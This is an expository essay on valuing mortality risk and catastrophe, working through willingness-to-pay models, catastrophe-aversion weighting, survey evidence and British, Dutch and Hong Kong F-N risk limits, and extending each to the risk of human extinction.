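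An event that would kill everyone can be easier to price than a smaller one that puts a few people at high risk. Cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 prevents 100 expected deaths among a million people, and so does cutting it by 1 in 100 among 10,000 people. Multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life gives $1 billion in both cases. In Hammitt's example, however, the million people would pay $992 million in total and the 10,000 people only $486 million.

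The covid-19 pandemic gave economists a reason to do this calculation for a whole country. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much of one year's consumption a society should be willing to give up to avoid the deaths. They took a utilitarian view, adding up everyone's well-being, and began with a linear formula:

share of a year's consumption = death rate × value of a year of life × years of life lost per victim

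The value of a year of life can be measured in years of consumption. The EPA's VSL was $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or $185,000 for each of the 40 years that a middle-aged American could expect to live. That is about six times what an American consumed in a year. Early COVID-19 projections from Imperial College London implied that 0.81 percent of the population would die without countermeasures, losing an average of 14.5 years each. Multiplying the death rate by the years lost and the value of each year puts the expected loss per person at 0.0081 × 14.5 × 6, or 70.5 percent of a year's consumption.

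This linear formula treats every dollar given up as equally painful, although people would give up restaurant meals before basic food. To correct for this, Hall and colleagues used a utility function in which a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has been cut in half. If x is the answer from the linear formula, the corrected answer is x ÷ (1 + x). The correction lowers the 70.5 percent to 41 percent. With a lower death rate of 0.44 percent, based on antibody tests in Indiana, it lowers the linear answer from 38 percent to 28 percent.

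The correction grows with the risk. At ten times the higher death rate, about 8 percent, the linear formula implies giving up seven years' consumption in a single year, while the corrected formula implies giving up 88 percent of one year's. The average victim of an extinction would also lose more years of life than the average covid victim, because children would die along with the old. If each victim loses 40 years, then even at a death rate of 0.81 percent the linear formula gives 194 percent of a year's consumption, and the corrected formula gives 66 percent.

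Luigi Zingales valued the lives at stake in the pandemic at $65 trillion, more than four times the $14.7 trillion that Americans were consuming a year. He assumed 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each, both far above the figures that Hall and colleagues used, and he did not account for each further cut in consumption hurting more than the last. Hall and colleagues' own figure was $6.1 trillion. They note that a country could also cut investment and spread the loss over several years, which would probably give a result between the linear and corrected estimates.

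### What people would demand to accept the risk

The discussion so far has considered what people would pay to reduce a risk they already face. Economists can also ask what compensation people would demand to accept a new risk. For small risks the two amounts are nearly the same, and official values mix them by drawing on both wage studies, which measure the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, and surveys, which ask what people would pay for safety. For large risks the amounts differ greatly, because people can't pay more than they own but can demand any amount of compensation.

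With a negative d, Hammitt's formula gives the compensation for added risk. The same person, who has $60,000 and already faces a 1 in 100 chance of dying, would demand the following amounts to accept equal increases in risk.

| Change in this year's risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $1,008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $10,900 |
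| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $260,000 |

For an extra risk of 1 in 10, she would demand $2.6 trillion. This figure shows how fast her demand grows once more money would do little to improve her life, though it is not a realistic prediction.

With other assumptions there is a point at which no sum is enough. In the utility function that Hall and colleagues used, a year of life at normal consumption is worth 6 units, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. Someone with those preferences who could have unlimited wealth for the rest of her life would gain one-sixth in well-being. She would turn it down if it came with more than a 1 in 7 chance of immediate death. (Charles Jones, one of the three, later applied similar reasoning to advanced AI.)

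This also clears up a puzzling remark by Martin and Pindyck in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), that a person might pay "much more than the VSL" to avoid certain death. In a footnote, they cite a contrary estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues, which puts the VSL at about $8.4 million and the payment to avoid certain death at only $447,000. The footnote is more believable, since few people could raise even the smaller sum. The remark could be true only of the compensation a person would demand to accept certain death.

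Which measure to use depends on who is entitled to what. An asteroid threatens people whether or not anyone acts, so it is natural to ask what they would pay to deflect it. If a company wants to expose everyone to a new danger for its own profit, it seems more natural to ask what compensation they would accept. The choice of measure matters little when the risk is one in a million. At 1 in 100 it changes the price more than fivefold, and at higher risks a test based on compensation may reject the project however large its benefits.

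The philosopher John Broome argued against the whole method in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a public project is certain to kill one person out of 100,000, and nobody knows which. Each of them might accept $100 for the risk, so the project passes the cost-benefit test if it brings in more than $10 million. Now suppose the government learns who will die. She would refuse any amount of money, so the project would fail. Broome objected that the verdict shouldn't depend on whether the government knows her name, when it knew all along that somebody would die.

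Defenders of the VSL usually answer that people really don't know who will die, and that they make choices on that basis. Anyone who drives to a restaurant accepts a small risk of death for a small benefit, but would refuse if she knew she would be killed on the way. A government that ruled out every project certain to kill someone could not build roads. This is a good answer when people share in the benefits and have some choice about the risk. But it is still uncomfortable to make a decision that is certain to kill people, even if no one knows who they will be.

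Extinction doesn't fit Broome's road example very well. A measure that adds a one in a million chance of extinction will almost certainly kill nobody, and if extinction does happen, everyone will die. People therefore know who the victims would be, but not whether there will be any. Each person faces the same gamble as the group, so the averages don't conceal an unknown victim who would refuse it. If everyone agreed to the gamble, Broome's objection would have less force here than against a road. But their agreement is hard to get, because nobody can opt out of an extinction risk the way they can avoid driving by staying at home.

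### Why catastrophes cannot be priced one at a time

Agencies evaluate each rule separately, which is reasonable when no rule is large enough to change how rich people are. Measures against catastrophes can be that large. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society can then go wrong by approving every measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to happen at a future date unless somebody prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Consumption is 1 today, and it would still be 1 then if neither happened. Welfare is the sum of −1/consumption for today and for the future date, so it is always negative, and numbers closer to zero are better. If nobody prevents either catastrophe, welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

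People pay for prevention by giving up a fixed share of their consumption, now and in the future. If they faced only one catastrophe, they would give up as much as 33 percent to prevent it. If they faced two, they would give up 40 percent to prevent one of them, because the other would make them poor and a further loss hurts poor people more. But they would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, rather than 80, because giving up the first 40 percent would leave them less to spare for the second payment.

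Now suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent. Either measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 35 is less than 40.

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent only one, because preventing the other would then be worth 33 percent of people's remaining consumption but cost 35 percent.

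Martin and Pindyck then generalize the example to catastrophes that strike at random and can recur. The benefits of preventing each catastrophe, measured in utility, add up, but the costs multiply because each new cost falls on people already made poorer by the earlier ones. Many small projects can therefore cause the same problem as a few large ones. Suppose a society faces a long list of identical threats. It would give up 2 percent of consumption to remove any one of them, and removing one costs 1.5 percent. It should remove only 17. If people are more averse to losing consumption, the number falls to nine or even six.

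Choosing projects one at a time, starting with the best, can miss the best overall policy. In one example with three catastrophes, preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost. A society that could prevent only one should choose that one, and preventing all three would be better than preventing it alone. But the best policy is to prevent only the second and third. An analyst therefore has to compare every possible combination.

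They also tried the method on seven real threats, including nuclear terrorism, a pandemic virus and climate change, using rough guesses for the likelihood and cost of each. According to the American Economic Association's *The strange economics of global disasters* (2015), people would be willing to pay to prevent any of the seven on its own, but only five were worth preventing when all seven were considered together. The most damaging, a climate catastrophe that permanently cut output by 20 percent, was one of the two left out, because it was relatively unlikely. Checking all 128 combinations of the seven threats is easy, but the guesses are the weak point, because a different guess about one threat can change whether another is worth preventing.

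In that paper, catastrophes make people poorer but kill nobody. Martin and Pindyck later added deaths by converting each one into a loss of consumption. Typical estimates put the VSL at about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. In their model, with utility again equal to −1/consumption, this makes a death as bad as permanently cutting one person's consumption to one-eighth of its former level. A pandemic that killed 5 percent of the population, about the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, would be as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

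*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017), an early draft of that work, has the fullest set of numbers. It compares a virus with a nuclear terrorist attack. The virus has about a 2 percent chance of striking each year and kills 5 percent of the population on average. The attack has about a 4 percent chance each year and lowers consumption by about 5.5 percent. People would give up 26.5 percent of consumption forever to be rid of the virus and 15.3 percent to be rid of the terrorism. To be rid of both, they would give up 35.7 percent, which is less than the 41.8 percent obtained by adding the two figures. If there were no virus, ending the terrorism would be worth only 12.5 percent of consumption.

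These shares depend heavily on the assumptions. The 26.5 percent for the virus drops to 10.2 percent if the model assumes a higher aversion to losing consumption, which also makes it discount a richer future more heavily. If the VSL is instead three times lifetime consumption rather than seven, the 26.5 percent drops to 13.4 percent. In their later paper, Martin and Pindyck estimate that ending the threat of pandemics is worth more than 10 percent of consumption, and they attribute a good part of that to the background risk of economic collapse.

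Martin and Pindyck defend using the VSL by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. In the virus example, that chance is about 2 percent of 5 percent, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is as large as the risks in the most dangerous jobs economists have studied. The defense fails for an event that kills everyone. In the model, the death of the entire population is exactly as bad as everyone living on one-eighth of their present consumption, which for Americans in 2017 would have been about $5,000 a year. Hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two. Martin and Pindyck themselves observe that most people would far rather live on a quarter of their normal consumption than die.

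For a measure that costs a few billion dollars a year, around 0.01 percent of American output, none of this has much effect on the budget. The links between catastrophes still matter in another way when the catastrophes are fatal, because in Hammitt's model the value of surviving this year depends on how long a person can expect to live afterwards. If several independent dangers could each end humanity within a few decades, removing one adds less to life expectancy than it would if it were the only danger, and removing a second adds more than removing the first did.

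## Whether many deaths at once should count for more than the same number apart

The law professor Cass Sunstein has compared three hazards: one certain to kill 200 people, one with an even chance of killing 400 or none, and one with a one in a million chance of killing 200 million. Each carries 200 expected fatalities, so the net-benefit test puts the same value on removing any of them. Sunstein would give priority to the last because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of all Americans, is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

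The economists Rheinberger and Treich (2016) discuss his example in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. They compare risks with the same expected number of deaths and call one more catastrophic if its possible death tolls are more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference. The net-benefit test is catastrophe neutral, meaning that it gives both risks equal weight.

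People's intuitions depend on who would die together. The American president and vice president fly on separate planes so that one crash can't kill them both. Schelling advised the opposite for a family of four who must choose among four planes, knowing that one is defective but not which. Each person has a one in four chance of dying however they split up. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they will probably all live, and if their plane is the defective one, none of them will be left to mourn the others.

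### Raising the death toll to a power

The usual way to give large accidents extra weight is to count N deaths in one event as if they were N^a separate deaths. For a hazard with several possible outcomes, the total is

weighted deaths = sum over outcomes of (probability × N^a)

If the exponent a is 1, the weighted total is the expected number of fatalities. If a is above 1, each death counts for more when others die in the same event. With an exponent of 1.4, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 separate deaths. If a is below 1, each death counts for less in a large accident, and with an exponent of 0.84 the same accident counts as much as 48 separate deaths. Bohnenblust and Slovic proposed in 1998 that analysts multiply the weighted deaths by the VSL to get a money value for the net-benefit test.

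The idea that the exponent a should be above 1 goes back to nuclear engineers in the 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Regulators have since written rules that give extra weight to large death tolls. Swiss guidelines for natural and technical hazards reportedly include aversion factors for them, and HSE reportedly uses an exponent of 1.4 to screen hazardous sites. A criterion line on an F-N graph has a similar effect if it is steep enough.

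In 1994, British Rail adopted two values of a statistical life, as Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) describe in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*. It used the road value of £715,330 for accidents over which people have a good deal of control, such as single deaths on platforms, and £2 million, or 2.8 times as much, for accidents that endanger many people with little or no control. The multiplier came from the judgment of people experienced in such decisions, who considered six factors, including dread and blame as well as the potential for catastrophe, so only part of it reflects the number of people who could die at once.

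Regulators chose these weights for accidents that kill tens or hundreds of people. The table also applies several exponents to 8 billion deaths. The last column shows the weighted benefit, per person alive, of a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, assuming a VSL of $10 million for each person.

| Exponent a | Weight per death if 100 die | Weight per death if 8 billion die | Benefit per person |
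|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.026 | $0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 96 | $960 |
| 1.4 | 6.3 | 9,100 | $91,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 billion | $80 billion |

With an exponent of 1, the $10 is what each person would pay for her own safety. With an exponent of 1.4, the measure would be worth buying even if it cost each person $91,000, which is more than the person in Hammitt's example owns.

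Two regulators who disagree only about whether a is 1.2 or 1.4 would give weights that differ by a factor of 2.5 for an accident with 100 deaths, and by a factor of 96 for an extinction. The multiplier also depends on where the weighting starts. If every death counted equally in accidents that kill up to 100 people, and the exponent of 1.4 applied only beyond that, the multiplier for extinction would be about 1,450 instead of 9,100.

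Another rule, for judging whether a risk is tolerable, adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the death toll to the expected number of deaths. A one in a million chance of 8 billion deaths has 8,000 expected deaths and a standard deviation of about 8 million. If the multiple is 2, the total is about 16 million, or 2,000 times the expected number. If the chance is one in a billion, the total is more than 60,000 times the expected number. The multiplier for extinction therefore rises as its probability falls, whereas under the power formula it is the same at any probability.

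### Sharing risk fairly

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, gave a reason for an exponent below 1. He proved that anyone who judges risks by the number of deaths, and who prefers to spread risk equally among people, must also prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a certain number equal to the gamble's average. That preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

Suppose one of two people is going to die, and everyone knows which. An official can share out the danger, so that each of them faces a separate 50 percent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one either way. But if the two risks are independent, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both people die and a 1 in 4 chance that both live. The weighted deaths are:

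one doomed person: 1^a = 1

shared risk: ½ × 1^a + ¼ × 2^a

The shared risk has the lower total only if 2^a is less than 2, so the official needs an exponent a below 1 if she thinks it fairer to share the danger. With an exponent of 1.4, the shared risk's total is 1.16, so she should leave the doomed person to die.

Suppose the same official must choose between one certain death and a coin toss that kills both people or neither. The coin toss has ½ × 2^a weighted deaths, which is less than 1 under the same condition, that a is below 1. Her preference for sharing risk therefore commits her to the coin toss, although it is the more catastrophic option. Likewise, with any exponent below 1, she would have to prefer an even chance of human extinction to the certain death of half of humanity.

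She can escape this by dropping the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. A lottery that picks exactly one of the two people to die gives them equal chances and never kills both. Any formula based on N alone scores the lottery the same as leaving a known person to die, because one person dies in both cases. Someone who cares about fairness can still prefer the lottery. Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent, which rules the lottery out. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out that his result therefore has limited relevance to real catastrophes. They extend it to dependent risks and show when more equal and more correlated risks make a situation more catastrophic.

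Another kind of fairness concerns outcomes. When some people die and others live, the survivors are better off than the victims, so anyone who dislikes that inequality has a reason to prefer that everyone share the same fate. Rheinberger and Treich observe that this kind of equality is greatest when either everybody dies or nobody does. By this standard, extinction would be the fairest disaster, but that is hard to accept as a reason to spend less on preventing it. This suggests that inequality between victims and survivors is a small part of what makes mass death bad.

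Catastrophe aversion can leave people worse off by their own standards. In both the coin toss and the lottery, each of the two people has a 50 percent chance of dying. If they care only about their own survival, neither would pay anything to replace the coin toss with the lottery, but a catastrophe-averse official would make them pay anyway. The same objection applies to charging each of 8 billion people $91,000 for a benefit that she values at $10. The objection is weaker if people care about who outlives them, as a parent might pay a lot to make sure that somebody is left to bring up the children.

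### Accidents as signals

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, argued that no function of the number of deaths can measure what an accident does to society. One reason is that people treat an accident as a signal of future trouble. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it made many Americans fear nuclear power. A bus crash that kills 40 people may change very little, because people already know that such crashes happen.

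If they are right, analysts should estimate the wider harm directly. When an accident shuts down an industry, the lost output counts as a cost, and when it leads people to switch to something more dangerous, the extra deaths belong in the total. An analyst who does this and also raises N to a power counts the same harm twice. Britain's rail inspectors had a rule of thumb that drew a similar distinction. They accepted safety measures that cost 1 or 2 times their benefits if the risk to each person was low, but 3 times if an accident could also have wider social consequences.

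This works well for disasters that leave many survivors. An event that killed a tenth of humanity might also bring down governments and cut off food supplies, and the famine could kill more people than the event itself. An analyst can add those deaths to N and leave the exponent at 1. After extinction, nobody is left to treat the event as a signal, and no society is left to suffer the wider harm. The calculation needs a separate entry for anything extinction destroys beyond the lives of the people alive at the time.

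### What people choose when researchers ask them

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground paid for research on how its passengers valued safety. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran the main study in early 1994 and published it in 1995. They brought together 30 groups of six to eight people who used both the Underground and cars. Participants discussed the questions in their groups but answered alone. Of the 222 who were asked, 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67 percent disagreed.

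Rheinberger and Treich go too far in reporting that the 67 percent thought separate accidents were worse, since some of these participants may have thought the two equally bad. In a clearer second question, participants chose between two safety schemes, each expected to prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. The scheme against small accidents was chosen by 46 percent and the scheme against large ones by 23 percent, while 31 percent thought them equally good.

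Those who preferred one scheme then said how many deaths the scheme against small accidents would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. The average answer implied that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. But averaging ratios can mislead. If half of a group thinks A is worth twice as much as B, and the other half thinks the opposite, the average ratio is 1.25 whether A's value is divided by B's or B's by A's. Jones-Lee and his colleagues later switched to a method that gives 1 in such a case, and the Underground figure fell to 0.79.

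Some of the participants' reasons had little to do with how bad the deaths would be. They doubted that spending could prevent large Underground accidents, because each has its own unpredictable cause. They were told that both schemes would prevent the same number of deaths, but they don't seem to have fully believed it. The study also found that preventing a death in a small Underground accident was worth 1.51 times as much as preventing a road death, or 1.16 times with the later method. Jones-Lee and Loomes attributed the difference to control, voluntariness and responsibility.

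Later British studies gave similar results. In 1998, only 20 percent of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. Soon afterwards, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. When researchers repeated the study with 150 people from the London commuter area, the share rose to just 23 percent. In 2003 the rail industry dropped its higher value for large accidents. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) reports the largest surveys, carried out in 2006 with nearly 3,000 people. Respondents valued preventing a passenger's death in a large collision 1.18 times as much as preventing one in a single-fatality accident. For a large fire in a tunnel, the ratio was 1.11.

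Jones-Lee and Spackman conclude that the public sees no case for a higher value in large accidents. That is a sensible reading for railways, but even ratios this close to 1 matter when an analyst extrapolates from them. If the large Underground accident kills 27 people, a ratio of 0.79 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.93 on the number of deaths. If the large rail collision kills ten, 1.18 corresponds to about 1.07. Applied to 8 billion deaths, the first exponent divides the loss by five and the second multiplies it by five. The losses from extinction implied by the two surveys therefore differ by a factor of about 25, although either survey would justify the same railway policy.

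Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, tested lay people and hazard experts on two tasks involving 1 to 100 potential deaths. Neither group was averse to large accidents. In one task, people chose between situations that differed in how often road accidents happened and how many people died in each. Their choices fitted an exponent of 0.84 on the number of deaths, which would make the simultaneous death of 8 billion people equivalent to about 200 million separate deaths. Afterwards, participants said that officials should answer for a series of small accidents, but saw a rare large one as a random act. They were partly judging the officials, and their reasoning would be a poor guide to a catastrophe that somebody had knowingly risked.

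Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of this kind. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. Some of the exceptions are weak. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 and an independent 1 in 100 risk for each member. The independent risks carry a 26 percent chance that two or more people die, and 100 of the 118 respondents chose the certain death. When other researchers repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks. A French study found strong aversion, but its sample was only 22 senior officials responsible for local safety.

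The third exception is a study of power generation, in which people asked about nuclear accidents paid more attention to the death toll than to the probability. Nuclear accidents frighten people more than road accidents do, and people have less control over them. The type of hazard may therefore explain why this study and Rheinberger's disagree. If so, no single exponent fits every hazard, and people might judge catastrophes from an unfamiliar technology more like nuclear accidents than road accidents.

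The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program leaves exactly 400 dead, while the other gives a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do, so the expected number of deaths is 400 under either program. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78 percent of people took the gamble, but 72 percent took the certain outcome when it described them as lives saved. James Druckman later used both descriptions in the same question, and 43 percent took the certain outcome.

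All of these choices were hypothetical, and few people have ever had to make them for a whole society. Psychologists also explain exponents below 1 in a way that makes them look like mistakes. Each additional death affects people less as the toll rises, just as they barely notice one more candle in a bright room. Someone who can't feel the difference between 100,000 and 200,000 deaths may still believe, on reflection, that the second is twice as bad. Most people would probably want a government to act on that belief.

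### Events that leave no survivors

Most of the studies in Rheinberger and Treich's list concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. The largest death toll, 200 million, comes from questions that Sunstein asked, and even that would leave most of humanity alive, so nobody in these studies was choosing between extinction and another outcome.

There are also reasons to expect people to answer differently about extinction. In one experiment, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara showed people different patterns of death tolls before asking about the disease that threatens 600 people. The patterns changed their choices, which suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have encountered, and nobody has encountered human extinction. People's usual reasons for choosing would also change, since extinction would leave no bereaved families to think about and no survivors to hold anyone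 accountable.

Weighting an event by a power of the number of deaths also makes extinction only slightly worse than near-extinction. With an exponent of 1.4, an event that kills 99 percent of humanity has 98.6 percent of the weight of one that kills everybody, and with an exponent of 2 it has 98 percent. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse must be counting something other than the people killed.

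## Frequency limits for mass-fatality accidents and their extension to extinction

Giving large accidents extra weight raises the value placed on preventing them, but a dangerous plant can still pass a cost-benefit test if it is profitable enough. Some regulators therefore also limit how often an accident of a given size may happen. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sets out how the British regulator makes decisions, explains that a test that only weighs costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. HSE believes that society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences would be too extreme, "however small the likelihood".

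Regulators usually draw these limits as lines on an F-N graph. The official limits stop at 1,000 deaths or fewer, but the same arithmetic can be applied to eight billion deaths.

### How to build an F-N curve

Suppose engineers identify four possible accidents at a chemical plant that could kill people nearby. They estimate how many people each would kill and how often it would happen. Then they keep a running total of the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident.

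| Accident | Deaths (N) | Times per million years | Accidents with N or more deaths per million years (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Explosion | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| Tank fire | 20 | 200 | 320 |
| Pipe leak | 3 | 2,000 | 2,320 |

The last column shows 120 for the explosion because accidents that kill 60 or more people include the toxic cloud. Plotting that column against the number of deaths gives the F-N curve, a staircase that descends to the right. Frequencies and death tolls both range widely, so engineers use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. A limit of the form F = C/N^k is then a straight line with slope −k. According to TU Delft's textbook *Safety Standards*, a plant's curve should in principle not rise above the line at any death toll.

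The plant's expected fatalities, 0.024 a year, equal the sum of the curve's values of F for every N from 1 to 400.

### The British, Dutch and Hong Kong limits

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a political decision about the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after some improvements. HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit the risk of a burst dam or a stadium crush. It calls its criteria "merely guidelines", but a page updated in July 2024 still presents the document containing them as the approach its inspectors use.

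HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, extended this single point into a line with a slope of −1, which gives F = 0.01/N. The invented plant meets this limit. It comes closest at 400 deaths, where the limit is 25 accidents per million years and the plant has 20.

HSE has since withdrawn that guidance. While it was in use, HSE had no other official criterion for societal risk, the risk of many deaths at once, and did not force companies to act when only the societal risk was high. Companies must still make risks below the limit "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The VPF is therefore used in decisions about risks below the limit, and the guidance mentioned a suggestion that companies might have to spend up to ten times the benefit.

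The Dutch line was much stricter for large accidents. A decree in the Staatsblad (2004), the official gazette, required authorities to compare the risk from hazardous sites with three values: 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These points lie on the line F = 0.001/N². For 400 deaths, the line allows one accident in 160 million years, so the invented plant's accident frequency is 3,200 times as high. For roads, railways and waterways, a later decree in the Staatsblad (2013) set a line that allows frequencies ten times as high.

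Authorities had to report the comparison when they approved a site or a land-use plan. The line was an orientation value, as Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains, and never a hard legal limit. Municipalities had some freedom in how they used it.

The line is no longer part of Dutch national law. The government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024) took effect in January 2024. Authorities must now take account of the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, but they no longer have to draw an F-N curve, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020). The government replaced the curve with maps of "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. An evaluation had found that the curve did not fit how officials and residents thought about danger. Some local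 governments have kept parts of the old approach. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* includes a reference value for group risk in the province's own policy.

Hong Kong draws two lines on a graph of accident frequency against number of deaths. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, risks below the lower line are acceptable, and operators must make risks in between as low as reasonably practicable. To avoid disasters with more than 1,000 deaths, the Hong Kong Planning Department adds a vertical line at 1,000 deaths that runs down to a frequency of once in a billion years.

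These guidelines are still in force and have a stronger legal basis than the British ones. They appear in the Hong Kong Planning Department's *Hong Kong Planning Standards and Guidelines*, a manual that planners should apply "with a degree of flexibility". But the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Technical Memorandum on Environmental Impact Assessment Process*, which the government issued under the city's environmental impact law, makes meeting the guidelines the criterion for projects that need a formal hazard assessment.

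### What the slope means

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths is the same at every point on a line with a slope of −1. On the British line, 50 deaths once in 5,000 years and 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year. A slope of −2 keeps frequency times the square of deaths constant, which corresponds to an aversion exponent of 2.

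Most plants could have accidents of many sizes, so the total matters too. If a plant's curve lies exactly on F = C/N, the frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people is the drop in F from n to n + 1, or about C/n². Each of those accidents kills n people, so they contribute about C/n expected deaths a year. Adding this up over any tenfold band of deaths, such as 10 to 100 or 1,000 to 10,000, gives

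C × ln 10 ≈ 2.3 × C

Every band gives the same result. On a line F = C/N², by contrast, accidents that kill n people contribute about 2C/n², so each band adds a tenth as much as the one before.

| Deaths per accident | Expected deaths a year on the British line | Expected deaths a year on the Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.023 | 0.00018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.000018 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.0000018 |
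| 10,000 to 8 billion | 0.136 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.0002 |

The total expected deaths that the British line permits keep growing as an analyst includes larger accidents. If the line extends to 8 billion deaths, two-thirds of that total comes from accidents that kill more than 10,000 people. The Dutch total converges, and 99 percent of it comes from accidents that kill at most 1,000 people.

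The case for regulators preferring the steeper line depends on people being averse to large accidents, and the surveys give little support for that. HSE moved away from such aversion in its guidance for chemical sites. It told inspectors to judge sites by expected deaths per year, noting that researchers had questioned the use of explicit aversion to scale.

### Extending the lines to eight billion deaths

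Putting N = 8 billion into the formulas gives the highest frequency of human extinction that each line would allow. The Hong Kong figure is the frequency at which the cut-off ends. The last column uses a VSL of $10 million.

| Limit | Highest frequency per year | Expected deaths a year | Value of removing the risk, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong cut-off | 10^-9 | 8 | $80 million |
| British line, slope −1 | 1.3 × 10^-12 | 0.01 | $100,000 |
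| Dutch line, slope −2 | 1.6 × 10^-23 | 1.3 × 10^-13 | About a ten-thousandth of a cent |

The British figure is one extinction in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch figure is 80 billion times smaller. A regulator who enforced it would have to reject an activity over a risk even if the net-benefit test justified spending almost nothing to remove that risk.

This exercise is only an illustration, since officials wrote the lines for single sites or activities and never meant them for extinction. It shows that the original limits do little to determine the answer. The Dutch line and the Hong Kong cut-off are both one in a billion a year at 1,000 deaths, but at 8 billion deaths they differ by a factor of 64 trillion. Nearly all of that difference comes from the slope, which the Dutch government set for accidents of 10 to 1,000 deaths.

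How strict the lines are also depends on what counts as one activity. HSE assesses a whole chemical site, pipeline or railway line as one activity, while Dutch officials calculated railway risk per kilometer. If every kilometer of a 100-kilometer railway exactly met the Dutch transport line, an accident with 50 or more deaths could happen somewhere along it once in 2,500 years, which is twice the frequency HSE would tolerate.

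A hazard that threatens everyone has no site boundary to settle the question. If 1,000 companies each kept to the extended British limit, their combined risk of causing extinction could still be one in 800 million a year. A limit for all of humanity would have to start from the total risk and divide it among the companies, and none of the three systems has a rule for doing that.

HSE also proposed its limit particularly for hazards that people have some choice about accepting, such as a chemical plant next to a housing estate, but people have no such choice about an extinction risk.

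### Whether anyone could show compliance

HSE values F-N curves partly because they let people compare industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with. For extinction, the nearest comparison is with the natural extinction rate, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on that rate.

They began with the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the probability of natural extinction is μ each year, the chance of surviving that long is

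(1 − μ)^200,000

If the annual probability of natural extinction, μ, were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving its first 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10 percent, and "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the true rate is probably lower than this too. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, and using that period instead lowers the probable bound to 1 in 870,000.

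Reasoning from survival could mislead, because nobody would be here to study the record if our ancestors had died out. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues judged that this was unlikely to affect their bounds. They also found the bounds consistent with how long other mammal species last.

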